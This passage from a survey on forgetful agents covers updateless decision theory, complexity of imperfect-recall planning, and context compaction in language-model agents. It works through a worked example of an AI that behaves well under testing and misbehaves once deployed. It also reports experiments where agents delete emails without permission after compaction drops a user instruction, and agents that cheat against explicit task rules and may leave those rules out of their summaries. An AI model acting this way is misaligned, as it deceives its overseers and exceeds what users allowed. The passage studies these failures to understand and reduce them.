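The fourth post calls an agent dynamically consistent if its earlier self never wants to take away its later self's freedom to choose. The post's one working example of an update rule that keeps an agent consistent comes from Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory, in which an agent considers a set of possible environments and maximizes its expected utility in the worst of them. Ordinary updating makes such an agent dynamically inconsistent, as it does an agent that uses Hurwicz's criterion.

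Suppose an agent chooses the plan with the best worst case across two possible environments. In both, an event occurs with probability 0.5. If it doesn't occur, the agent gets 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. If it does, the agent can take a sure 0.4 or gamble, which yields 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. Before the agent knows whether the event will occur, planning to gamble has an expected value of 0.5 in either environment, while planning to take the sure 0.4 has an expected value of 0.7 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The agent plans to gamble because 0.5 is better than a worst case of 0.2. Once the event occurs, the worst case is 0 for the gamble and 0.4 for the sure option, so the agent switches.

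Kosoy's rule prevents this by having the agent keep two extra numbers for each environment: the probability λ that it would get into its present situation, and the expected utility b that comes from the cases where it doesn't. The agent then values an option as

λ × (expected utility from here on) + b

In the example, λ is 0.5 in both environments, and b is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. The values are the same as before the event, so the agent still gambles. It needs to know what it would have done in the other branches to calculate λ and b, but not what it will do from now on.

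This suggests a way to reduce computation. An agent that tracks how its action in each situation affects every other situation needs about 2 × 2⁴⁰ numbers for 20 observations, or 2.2 trillion, even if each effect is assumed to be independent of the rest of the plan. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, it can instead track only how its later actions affect its present expected utility, which takes about 2 × 2²⁰ numbers, or 2.1 million. It might know from experience that keeping secrets tends to benefit it, without knowing in which branches. This count still doubles with each new observation. Grouping similar situations could reduce it much further, but Diffractor knows of no principled way to do this.

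### Asking an earlier self new questions

An agent that defers to its earlier beliefs needs to know what those beliefs imply about situations it had never considered. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* explains why a logical inductor can't simply supply these estimates, though it seems suited to the task. Its probabilities are prices in a market where simulated traders bet on mathematical statements. The price of one statement can depend on the price of any other, so finding a single probability requires working out all of them together. On any given day, the traders have also considered far fewer statements than there are situations to ask about. If they could bet on all the rest, the market would have to track an enormous number of bets to make sure no trader spent more than it had.

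Diffractor's repair sorts the statements by length, like guests on the floors of an infinitely tall hotel. Traders start at the bottom with a limited sum and carry what is left to the next floor. When they bet on a statement, they may look only at prices on the same floor or below. The agent can then work out what its earlier self would have believed about a long statement by solving a finite number of finite problems. But this creates new difficulties:

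- Traders can't use the price of a long statement to correct that of a shorter one. Diffractor's argument for UDT1.01 needs such corrections, because it assumes that the agent's expected utility now equals the average of what it expects to estimate later.
- A trader can push a price to an extreme with very little money. The market may therefore indicate that the agent's action in almost every situation has a large effect on its past, which would tie the agent to bad early decisions. Auctions, where traders must put down real money to claim a large effect, might help, but nobody has worked out how.
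- A trader that bets on very long statements has to wait a long time to get its money back. Prices far up the hotel can therefore be worthless, and with them the agent's early beliefs about its distant future.

If an agent consults its earlier self, it needs a rule for how long that earlier self may think. Suppose Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, asks for $10 because the digit is even, and says it would have paid $100 if the digit were odd. For the trillionth digit, this seems much like the original problem, although the branch with the prize is now logically impossible. For the third digit, which is obviously 4, paying seems foolish. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* proposes letting the earlier self think for a time proportional to the length of the question. That is enough time to recognize the third digit but not to compute the trillionth, so the agent pays only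 when Omega uses the trillionth. A commenter replies that the choice should depend on whether the agent trusts Omega not to have computed the digit before making the offer, rather than on how hard the digit is to compute.

### Locking in early mistakes

The main objection to choosing a plan at the start is that the agent knows least then, so a mistake in its prior may govern everything it does later. Suppose the prior gives some weight to a world that rewards the agent for following one routine and severely punishes any departure from it. An updateless agent could follow that routine forever, even after seeing evidence that it isn't in that world, because it still weighs how its choice would have turned out there.

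An agent that updates avoids this, but it also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Diffractor looks for a middle way by measuring influence, which is how much changing the agent's action in one situation changes the probability of what happens in another. As a rough guide, concern for the start dominates a decision if the agent's influence on the start exceeds the prior probability of its present situation. After 20 observations, each with two equally likely values, any particular history has a prior probability of about one in a million. An early belief in even a tiny influence on the start could therefore outweigh everything the agent now sees.

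If the total influence of all situations on the start is at most 1, the agent defers to its first self at most once on average, which limits the harm from early mistakes. The expected number of deferrals is the sum of the prior probabilities of the situations where the agent defers. Each of these probabilities is smaller than the influence in that situation, so their sum is also at most 1. But this average is calculated with the prior, so the agent may keep deferring in a history that had a very low prior probability. An agent with a mistaken prior is most likely to end up in such a history.

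UDT1.01 reduces the danger further by using later beliefs wherever an earlier self would have agreed to wait. How much an agent needs to bind itself then depends on how much it can trust its later self. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, which it calls tiling. Earlier work required agents to prove that their later actions would meet some standard, but Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. The paper instead considers agents that maximize expected utility, and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT.

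## How hard is it to find a good plan for an agent that forgets?

An agent with perfect recall can find its best plan by starting at the last step and working backwards. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that a computer can find such a plan in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the decision tree. The tree may be huge, since it grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the computer never has to compare all the plans. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for every forgetful agent, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists.

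### Why working backwards fails

Suppose the payment agent will forget which account the check showed. To work backwards, it would first decide which account to pay. If it goes on only when the check shows one particular account, old or new, it should pay that account. But whether it should go on after seeing the check depends on which account it will pay, so it can't settle either step first.

This doesn't happen under perfect recall, because all histories in an information set then contain the same earlier actions by the agent. If the agent changes the probability of those actions, the probability of every history in the set changes by the same factor, so the best choice at that information set stays the same. With absentmindedness, there isn't even an order to work in, because one information set can be both an earlier and a later step.

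Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which developers test an agent before they deploy it. The agent would like to misbehave, which earns it 10 once it is deployed, while behaving well earns it 1. Before deployment, the developers run a test with probability 4/5, and if the agent passes, they run a second test, again with probability 4/5. An agent that misbehaves in a test gets 0 and is never deployed. Tests and deployment look the same to it, so its whole plan is a single number g, the probability of behaving well. The developers deploy it with probability 0.2 + 0.8g(0.2 + 0.8g), and the plan is worth

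U(g) = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g) = 2 − 0.2g + 4.96g² − 5.76g³

The best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. But always misbehaving (g = 0), which is worth 2, is a local maximum, because the value first falls slightly as g increases, to 1.998 at g = 0.02. A search that starts at g = 0 and only moves uphill will stay there.

An agent with several information sets can get stuck in another way. Take again the example by Tewolde and colleagues in which an agent can earn 5 only by going left and then right at two points that it can't tell apart, but without its third action. The full example has another step: once the agent has gone right, at either point, it chooses X or Y without knowing whether it went left first. It gets the 5 only if it chooses X, and it gets 1 for going right at once and choosing Y. Everything else earns nothing. If r is the probability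 of going right and x the probability of choosing X, the plan is worth

U(r, x) = 5(1 − r)rx + r(1 − x)

The best plan is r = 1/2 and x = 1, which is worth 5/4. Always going right and choosing Y is worth 1, and changing that plan at only one of the two information sets lowers its value. Every plan with r = 0.8 is worth 0.8, whatever x is, so an agent that adjusts its plan gradually can't get from this plan to the best one without passing through a plan worth 0.8.

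The value of a plan is always a polynomial in the action probabilities, and every polynomial can arise in this way. Take 2x²y − 3xyz, where x, y and z are the agent's probabilities of saying yes at three different choices. Chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks the first, the agent faces choice x twice and choice y once, and gets 4 if it says yes every time. If it picks the second, the agent faces each of the three choices once, and gets −6 if it says yes every time. The payoffs are twice the coefficients because chance picks each term only half the time. A fast planning method for an agent that forgets would therefore also be a fast method for maximizing polynomials, which mathematicians have long known to be hard.

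### Best plans and equilibria

NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. The hardest of them are called NP-complete, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. In planning, the yes/no question is whether any plan is worth at least some amount t. Answering it exactly is at least as hard as solving an NP-complete problem, and may be harder. The exact problem is complete for the class ∃ℝ, which means that it is as hard as deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers. A further difficulty is that the best plan may use irrational probabilities, which nobody can write out in full.

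An approximate answer might be easier to find, but how much easier depends on how fast we let the running time grow as the permitted error, ε, shrinks. Under a strict standard, the running time may grow with the number of digits of accuracy, which is 6 for an error of at most one millionth. Under a lenient standard, it may grow with 1/ε, which is 1,000,000 for the same error. The table shows the results for a single agent, as collected in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

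| Task | Exact | Approximate, strict standard | Approximate, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some plan is worth at least t | ∃ℝ-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an EDT equilibrium | no known result | PLS-complete | polynomial time |
| Find a CDT equilibrium | no known result | CLS-complete | polynomial time |

Finding a nearly optimal plan is hardly easier than finding the best one. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a computer only has to distinguish cases where some plan reaches a target value t from cases where every plan falls short of t by at least 0.1. This problem is still NP-complete. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best value can be hard even if the agent has only one information set and never takes more than three steps, or if the agent is never absentminded and always has just two options. But if there is a fixed limit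 on the total number of actions across all information sets, a computer can find a nearly optimal plan in polynomial time, however large the tree is. This makes the problem easy for a driver who faces a thousand identical exits.

Problems in PLS and CLS always have a solution, which one can find by making improvements until no more are possible, though this may take an enormous number of improvements. The search moves between separate alternatives in PLS and along a smooth surface in CLS.

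An agent can find an approximate EDT equilibrium by going through its information sets one at a time, switching to the best rule at each while leaving the rest of the plan unchanged. It stops when no switch would gain more than ε. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, this takes at most 1/ε switches, which meets the lenient standard but not the strict one. The results in the table assume a fixed limit on the number of actions at each information set. Without this limit, finding the best rule at a single information set can be too hard, and no algorithm meets even the lenient standard unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

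A plan is a CDT equilibrium exactly when no small permitted change raises its value to first order, so an agent can look for one by gradient ascent. Checking whether a plan is a CDT equilibrium is also easy, because the agent only needs to compare individual actions. To check for an EDT equilibrium, it has to consider every possible mixture of actions, since a mixture may do better than the plan even when no single action does.

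Tewolde and colleagues ask whether CDT is more suitable for agents with limited computing power because its equilibria are easier to find. But these equilibria are easier to find partly because CDT accepts more plans. In the testing example, a causal agent that always misbehaves is in equilibrium. An evidential agent compares all values of g and finds the best one, as it always does when it has only one information set. With two information sets, it can also get stuck at a plan that isn't the best, such as the plan worth 1 in the left-right problem.

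An equilibrium can also be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. In the example of the agent storing two halves of a file, storing both on server A would still be an equilibrium even if storing both on server B were worth a million. The agent can't solve this by looking only for good equilibria, because deciding whether there is an equilibrium worth at least t is NP-hard for both theories.

A game between several forgetful players who randomize separately at each step may have no Nash equilibrium. Suppose a footballer chooses a side before the whistle and again just before taking a penalty, when she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will cover it. If she tosses a coin each time, her choices often fail to match, and she would do better to settle on one side. Either way,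 one of them wants to change their plan. Deciding whether a game with forgetful players has a Nash equilibrium, even an approximate one, is complete for a complexity class one level above NP. Finding a CDT equilibrium, which always exists, is only about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game.

### Forgetting that does little harm

Some forgetful agents are easier to plan for. An agent with A-loss recall forgets only its own moves, and a computer can find its best plan in polynomial time. The payment agent that forgets which account it paid has A-loss recall, but the one that forgets what the check showed does not. Tewolde and colleagues also mention skew well-formed games, where, roughly, what the agent forgets makes little difference to the rest of the game.

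Finding the best plan remains NP-hard even without absentmindedness. Ruling out absentmindedness does give EDT and CDT the same equilibria, and since the agent then gains nothing from randomizing, a computer can search through a finite list of plans.

People who build poker programs use mild forgetting deliberately. Poker is too large to solve directly, so they solve a smaller version in which the program forgets unimportant details of earlier rounds, which leaves room for more detail about the current one. The first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em used such versions. Unlike someone who has to delete patient data by law, the designers could choose what to forget, and they could judge the result by how well it worked in the full game.

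Many of these programs rely on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which improves the plan separately at each information set. It scores each action there as if the player had done everything it could to reach that information set. Under perfect recall, the meaning of this assumption is clear because only one sequence of the player's own actions leads there. But the forgetful payment agent can reach the sending step by going on after either "new account" or "old account", and a score that assumes it goes on in both cases ignores what its plan actually does. For an absentminded agent, it isn't even clear whether "reaching" an information set means reaching it once or several times. CFR's guarantees therefore extend only to narrow kinds of forgetting, such as those in skew well-formed games.

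### A benchmark with 61 problems

Until recently, researchers mostly studied forgetful agents with pen and paper. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published a set of 61 larger problems, with trees of up to 23 million points, to compare methods for finding plans. There are three types:

- **Simulation problems** extend the testing example to several scenarios and repeated deployment.
- **Detection problems** ask the agent to find hidden groups of suitable candidates in a network, for example possible blood donors. For privacy reasons, it forgets having looked at anyone unsuitable. This resembles a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every miss.
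- **Random problems** have randomly generated trees and payoffs.

The commercial program Gurobi searches for the best plan and can prove that it has found it. The other methods search only for a CDT equilibrium. Projected gradient descent, despite its name, here changes the plan slightly to raise its expected payoff, then corrects the probabilities so that they are valid. AMSGrad does the same but adjusts its step sizes using the gradients from earlier steps.

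At each information set, regret matching keeps a running total for each action of how much more that action would have earned than the current mixture, by CDT's calculation. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals. The variant RM+ resets negative totals to zero. If the absentminded driver starts by continuing with probability 1/2, RM+ changes this to 1, then 0.2, 0.656, 0.664 and 0.666, quickly approaching the best plan of 2/3. Unlike the gradient methods, regret matching has no step size to tune.

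| Method | Problems solved to the required precision | Average rank by value of plan | Average rank by convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 6.25 | 8.00 |
| Projected gradient descent | 72.1% | 4.99 | 5.08 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 4.16 | 3.35 |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 3.93 | 2.80 |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 3.79 | 2.70 |

Most problems had a time limit of four hours. Gurobi never finished on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 points, or on other problems with more than about 20,000. RM+ had the best average rank for convergence and tied for the best rank for value with a variant that tries to predict the next slope. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently beats gradient descent and is often orders of magnitude faster.

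That holds for plain gradient descent on some problems, but the margin varies. On the largest simulation problem, gradient descent took 45 minutes and RM+ took 7, and both found equally good plans. AMSGrad did better than gradient descent. It reached the required precision on all but one of the 61 problems and often found the best plans on the random ones. But it had an advantage, because Tewolde and colleagues tried 27 settings for each problem and reported the one that converged best. On the large detection problems, AMSGrad usually converged first but to a worse plan. For example, on one with 3.8 million points, it finished in 39 minutes with a plan worth 15.48, while regret matching ran out of time with a plan worth 15.80.

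On six small simulation and detection problems that Gurobi finished, all of these methods found a plan of the same value as Gurobi's. They seem to do less well on the random problems. On one with 24,000 points, Gurobi ran out of time, but the best plan it had found had a value of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for AMSGrad and 0.66 for the other methods. Nobody knows the best value for the largest problems, so we can't tell how close the methods come to it.

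The fast methods can also fail badly on specially constructed problems. In one example from Tewolde and colleagues, a plan's value is (xᵏ − ε)²/ε, where x is a probability. With ε = 0.1 and k = 20, the best plan is x = 1, worth 8.1. But any search that goes uphill from a starting point below 0.89 ends at x = 0, worth 0.1, so a random start ends there 89% of the time. In another example, the best plan is to choose each of two actions half the time. Regret matching overshoots this plan on its first step and gets stuck at the worst plan, while gradient descent finds the best plan if it starts close enough.

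### Learning a plan that uses only the latest observation

So far, the agent has known the whole tree. In reinforcement learning, it doesn't know the probabilities or rewards and has to find a good plan by trial and error. The simplest forgetful learner has a memoryless policy, so its action depends only on its current observation. With 4 actions and 20 possible observations, there are about a trillion such policies that don't use chance. Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best of them is NP-hard, even if the agent knows all the probabilities and rewards.

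Learning methods have the same problem as working backwards. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken closer to the reward the agent received plus the estimated value of the next state. If the agent sees only observations, one estimate has to cover all the states that look alike. How often the agent is in each of those states depends on what it does elsewhere, so changing the plan at one observation can make the estimates for others wrong. There may be no policy that is best for every observation.

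*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) tests how much this matters in practice. The agent has to reach the bottom-right square of a two-by-two grid. It can't see where it is, but it can ask which row or column it is in, and it forgets the answer as soon as it moves. A good plan is to ask for the column before every move, then go right from the left column and down from the right one. Kohler and colleagues gave the agent a small reward for asking, chosen so that this plan was the best memoryless policy that doesn't use chance.

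Q-learning found this policy in only 3% of runs. When the agent could see its position, it found the best policy in 50% of runs. In a related experiment, the most common result was a policy that never asks and always makes the same move. Learners that could see the true position during training, but not afterwards, found the best policy more often, though still not reliably. The same methods consistently succeeded on simple classification tasks, where the agent's action doesn't affect which case comes next. This suggests that the missing information caused the failures, rather than the form of the policy.

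These percentages average over many settings of the learning methods, including poor ones, so a carefully tuned learner might do better. The experiment covers only one tiny grid, but the problem's size is unlikely to explain the failures, since a person can work out the best plan for four squares by hand. Kohler and colleagues recommend first training a policy with full information, then training a simpler one to imitate it.

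### Adding a little memory

A small memory can help a lot if it stores the right things. In the tiger problem, for example, the agent only has to store the current lead. If it opens a door when the lead reaches three in either direction, it needs just five memory states, one for each lead from −2 to +2.

But an agent that has to learn what to store faces a larger search. We can treat an agent with m memory states as a memoryless one that observes its current memory state along with the world, and chooses its next memory state along with each action. With two actions and two observations, there are 4 deterministic policies without memory, 256 with two memory states and about 16.8 million with four.

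Many learners use a recurrent neural network instead, such as an LSTM (long short-term memory). The network's memory is a list of numbers that it updates after each observation. Training has to teach the network both what to remember and how to use that memory, so if it performs badly, it may be unclear which of the two it failed to learn.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, argue that common benchmarks don't separate these causes. Making a task longer or more random makes the past harder to remember, but it may also make it harder to choose well even with a perfect memory. Wang and colleagues instead describe a task by its "memory demand structure", a set of past steps that is enough to predict what happens next as well as the full history would. If the agent can see the true state, it needs only the present step. In a T-maze, where a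 sign at the start shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor, it must remember the sign until it reaches the turn.

Some histories have several such sets, which may not overlap, so agents can succeed by remembering different things. Wang and colleagues suggest looking at the smallest set or the most recent one, because memory models have limited room and tend to lose older information first. They also build tasks whose memory demands they can adjust. In one series, the next observation depends on the last one, two, three or four observations. Another method changes what the agent must remember without changing the underlying problem over belief states. An agent that could compute its belief state perfectly would find all versions equally hard, so if a learner does worse on one version, its memory is the likely cause.

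## What happens to a language-model agent's plan when its history is compressed?

An agent built on a language model keeps most of its memory as text, which includes the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of its actions. In a long job, this text outgrows what the model can read at once, so the agent replaces it with a shorter version and continues from that. Engineers call this compaction. The agents in the earlier sections could forget what they had seen or done, but they still had their plan. A language-model agent can lose its plan too, because much of the plan is in the same text.

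### From the full history to a summary

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most of these agents run. The user sends a message. The agent passes the model all the text accumulated so far, along with standing instructions called the system prompt. The model's reply may contain requests to use tools, for example to read a file or search the web. The agent carries out these requests, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, which can take dozens of calls.

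The model retains nothing between calls, so each call has to include everything the model should consider. The context window limits how much text fits into one call, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Several recent models accept about a million tokens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents usually compact when they have filled 90–95% of the window. Some compact much earlier, because models tend to reason worse over long texts. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

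In most systems, the model doing the task also writes the summary. UK AISI's *Compaction*, a documentation page for the institute's testing software, lists alternatives: using the model provider's own compaction service, deleting old tool results and reasoning, or trimming the history to a set percentage. After a typical compaction, the model sees the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some agents also keep the original task or the last few steps word for word.

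The agent can store the full history on disk, but it normally works only from the summary. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, condensing 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 costs about $13 and takes at least 26 minutes, which is far too expensive and slow to repeat for every message. Each new summary therefore builds on the previous one, and anything missing from one summary is usually missing from all later ones.

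If two histories lead to the same summary, and nothing else in the model's input differs, the model chooses each action with the same probability in both cases. The two histories then form one information set. Suppose the payment agent compacts its history just before or just after sending the money, and either way the summary is "The supplier uses the new account. Pay invoice 17 and log it." If the agent has already paid, it will probably pay again. One path can include both points, so the summary makes the agent absentminded.

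A summary can also contain a false statement, for example that the agent has paid when it hasn't. An agent that knows it has forgotten whether it paid can allow for both possibilities, but one with a false summary has no particular reason to doubt the false statement more than the others.

### Resuming a successful run

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from compression in *CompAct-Bench*, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches for hard-to-find facts, 96 repairs to software projects, and 25 office tasks. They cut one successful run of each task after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps. Twelve recent models then each compressed the history up to the cut to about a tenth of its length, with the original instructions kept in full. The agent continued from the summary, with its files as they had been at the cut, and could take only as many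 further actions as the successful run had needed.

On average, the agent now completed 56.7% of the tasks. It completed 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models, and 46.0% with summaries by the worst. Where the run was cut had opposite effects on search and coding. The last two columns show how the agent did on coding tasks without a summary.

| Cut after | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files as left | Coding, files reset to the start |
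|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

A search agent's progress is what it has read and ruled out, which exists only in its history, so a later cut can lose more. A coding agent's progress is largely in the files it has edited. After the earliest cut, the agent did about as well with the files alone as with the files and a summary. When the cut came later, the summary raised its success rate by about 14 points, perhaps because it listed decisions and failed attempts that the files didn't show.

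The overall figure probably overstates the harm. An agent doesn't take the same number of steps each time, so some continuations would have run out of actions even with the full history. Each cut point also had its own set of tasks, although Chen and colleagues balanced the sets by length. The coding histories averaged only 5,500 tokens at the latest cut, so an agent would rarely need to compact them in practice.

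In failed runs where the summary omitted something critical, the agent repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often than in other failed runs. In those where the summary presented a guess as settled, the agent was more likely to stop early with a wrong result than to run out of actions. These are correlations among failures, so they don't prove that the errors in the summaries caused the behaviour. But the repeated work is what we would expect if a summary had merged "done" and "not done" into one information set. The harm from repeated work depends on the action, since a second search only uses up steps but a second payment loses money.

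Chen, Pan and colleagues give examples from real runs of other agents. One agent was looking for a first name and had partly confirmed "Tom", with two other candidates still to check. The summary listed only the other two, so the agent never returned to Tom, the right answer. Another agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but leave them in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. About 90% of the failures in these runs were omissions like the one in the first example.

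### Longer jobs with stronger models

Compaction can be almost harmless when the agent's work is saved in files. Salle and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex three kinds of long task: writing code to replicate research papers, rebuilding a program from its observable behaviour, and training a small language model. They set the agents to compact their history at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest threshold, while all three models compacted no more than twice at the highest.

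The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly depended on the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards, but its score for rebuilding programs hardly changed. The results for training a model varied too much to show any effect. The sample was small, with three papers, two programs and two runs for each task and setting.

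Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes, no user intervenes, and the agent can reread its files to find out how far it has got. But the files show only what the agent has done. If the user has asked it not to touch a certain folder, the agent can't learn this from the folder, which looks the same as one that nobody mentioned.

### Instructions that disappear

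*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies "side constraints", which are standing instructions about how to do a task. In the first experiment, an agent using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete. The user had told it not to act until told to. After 100,000 tokens, the agent compacted its history, and a scripted message asked it to continue but did not give it permission to delete anything.

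In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The instruction appeared in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where it was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was present (8%). Losing the instruction therefore seems to explain most of the deletions, but not all of them, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction.

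Wang and colleagues then built a larger test suite called ConPACT. They inserted 15 different constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, and checked whether each was still present after compaction. On average, 17% survived. Constraints survived more often if they came late in the history, if the user called them important or repeated them, or if the history was short. Rules about how to reach an answer survived least often. The suite also includes 126 constraints that people wrote when reporting software problems, and no compaction method kept more than 28.6% of these.

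Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 recorded sessions of people working with a coding agent, where 81% of 269 instructions survived the next compaction, or about 75% when a second model judged. Part of the difference comes from what they counted as instructions. More than a third of theirs described features to build, which Wang and colleagues would treat as the task itself, and summaries lost only 6% of those. The summaries lost 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Even these losses are far smaller than those in ConPACT, which mostly tested smaller models.

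Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In the program-building tasks, the user's first message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to preserve constraints, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

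In these runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction, so forgetting the rules can't be what started it. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even cause the forgetting, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it in its summary.

If an agent loses a result that it worked out for itself, it can repeat its reasoning and arrive at the same plan, provided it has enough evidence. But if it loses an instruction to ask the user first, it can't recover that instruction by reasoning about the files.

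### What a summary has to keep

Let f(h, q) be the right decision after history h if q comes up next, where q may be a question from the user or a new observation. If there is always exactly one right decision, a summary C(h) is enough for making it only if

C(h) = C(h′) implies f(h, q) = f(h′, q) for every q that may come up

Two histories may share a summary only if the difference between them will never matter. In ordinary planning under uncertainty, the belief state meets this condition as long as the possible states of the world include what the user has asked for.

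The condition also determines how long the summary must be. Suppose an agent has paid some of 1,000 invoices and may later have to say whether it paid any particular one. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of paid and unpaid invoices, and each needs its own summary, so the summary must hold at least 1,000 bits. If the agent knew in advance which invoice would come up, one bit would be enough.

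Tirmazi and colleagues extend this to summaries that allow some errors. They compare compaction to a problem in which one person knows the history, another knows only the question, and the first may send the second a single message. They prove that, for a given limit on the error rate, the shortest summary is exactly as long as the shortest message, so known results about such messages also apply to summaries. For the 1,000 invoices, an agent that may answer wrongly 11% of the time still needs about 500 bits. Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that for some sets of questions, an agent that can only select passages from its history needs more space than one that can write new text.

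They tested Anthropic's compaction service on a problem of this kind. They gave it 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether an item was in the set. Answers based on its output were wrong almost as often as random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for storing a set approximately in little space, made far fewer errors at the same size. The task is unusual for a prose summary, but the result shows that the service was far from the theoretical limit.

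Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, describe compaction as a rate-distortion problem, which means making as few errors as possible within a limited amount of space. If the summary has B bits and the later question is Q, with Y as the correct answer, the probability of an error is at least

(H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log |𝒴|

as long as B is smaller than the amount of information from the history that the answer requires. H(Y | Q) measures in bits how uncertain the answer is to someone who knows the question but not the history, and |𝒴| is the number of possible answers. If the answer is a random 20-bit code and the summary has room for only 9 bits, the agent will be wrong at least (20 − 9 − 1)/20 = 50% of the time.

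This bound is weak when there are many possible questions, because it counts only the information needed for one answer. For yes/no questions, it is never above zero. In the invoice example, not knowing the question in advance increases the required space from 1 bit to 1,000. Colaco and Lahjouji also claim that this kind of increase equals the uncertainty about the question, which in the example is only about 10 bits.

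However, lack of space can't explain most of the failures in the experiments. The instruction "Ask before deleting anything" is only four words long, so the summary had room for it, but the model that wrote the summary left it out because it wrongly predicted what would matter later.

### Protecting or recovering what matters

One remedy is to store the user's instructions separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read every user message and copy any constraints into a list, which the agent then attached to each summary. On questions with two possible answers, the agent chose the one that respected the constraint 93–96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it. Asking the summarizing model to pay special attention to constraints helped much less, and the model still lost more than 60% of them in long chats. The list preserves only instructions,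 so it won't show whether the agent has already paid an invoice, and it has to be updated when the user withdraws a rule.

Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, delete parts of the history instead of summarizing it. As the agent works, it marks each stretch as exploration or action and notes which exploration each action relied on. When the text gets too long, a fixed rule deletes the oldest finished actions first, because their effects should be visible in the files. It removes a piece of exploration only after the actions that relied on it are gone, and it never removes the user's messages.

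GPT-5.4 worked through whole benchmarks in a single session, including one with 89 tasks, and did about as well as it did with a fresh session for each task. But the tasks were independent, so this shows that old history did no harm and is little evidence of whether the agent retained what it needed. With a tighter limit on the text, the agent explored the same code again and took up to twice as long. Deleting finished actions from the history would also be dangerous for a payment agent that can't check the bank's records, because it might forget a payment and make it again.

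Slipstream checks the summary before discarding the full history. Normally the agent stops while the model writes the summary and then works only from that summary, so its later steps can't be used to find what the summary left out. Slipstream instead lets the agent keep working from the full history while the summary is written. A second model call then compares the summary with the two to four steps the agent has just taken. If those steps relied on something the summary lacks or changes, the system repairs the summary from the original text. When Chen, Pan and colleagues let the agent continue but left out the check, accuracy hardly improved, so the check accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

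This works well for mistakes that show up quickly. In coding tasks, 88% of the observed errors first affected the agent's behaviour within three steps. But a rule about deleting emails may not matter for another hundred steps, and a summary that omits it could pass the check.

An agent can also save its full history to a file before compacting, so that nothing is lost. Salle and colleagues tried this and told the agent where the file was. On the research papers, having the file made little difference to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it. One possible reason is that an agent won't search the file unless it suspects something is missing, and a fluent summary gives it no reason to suspect this.

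### Making the loss less harmful

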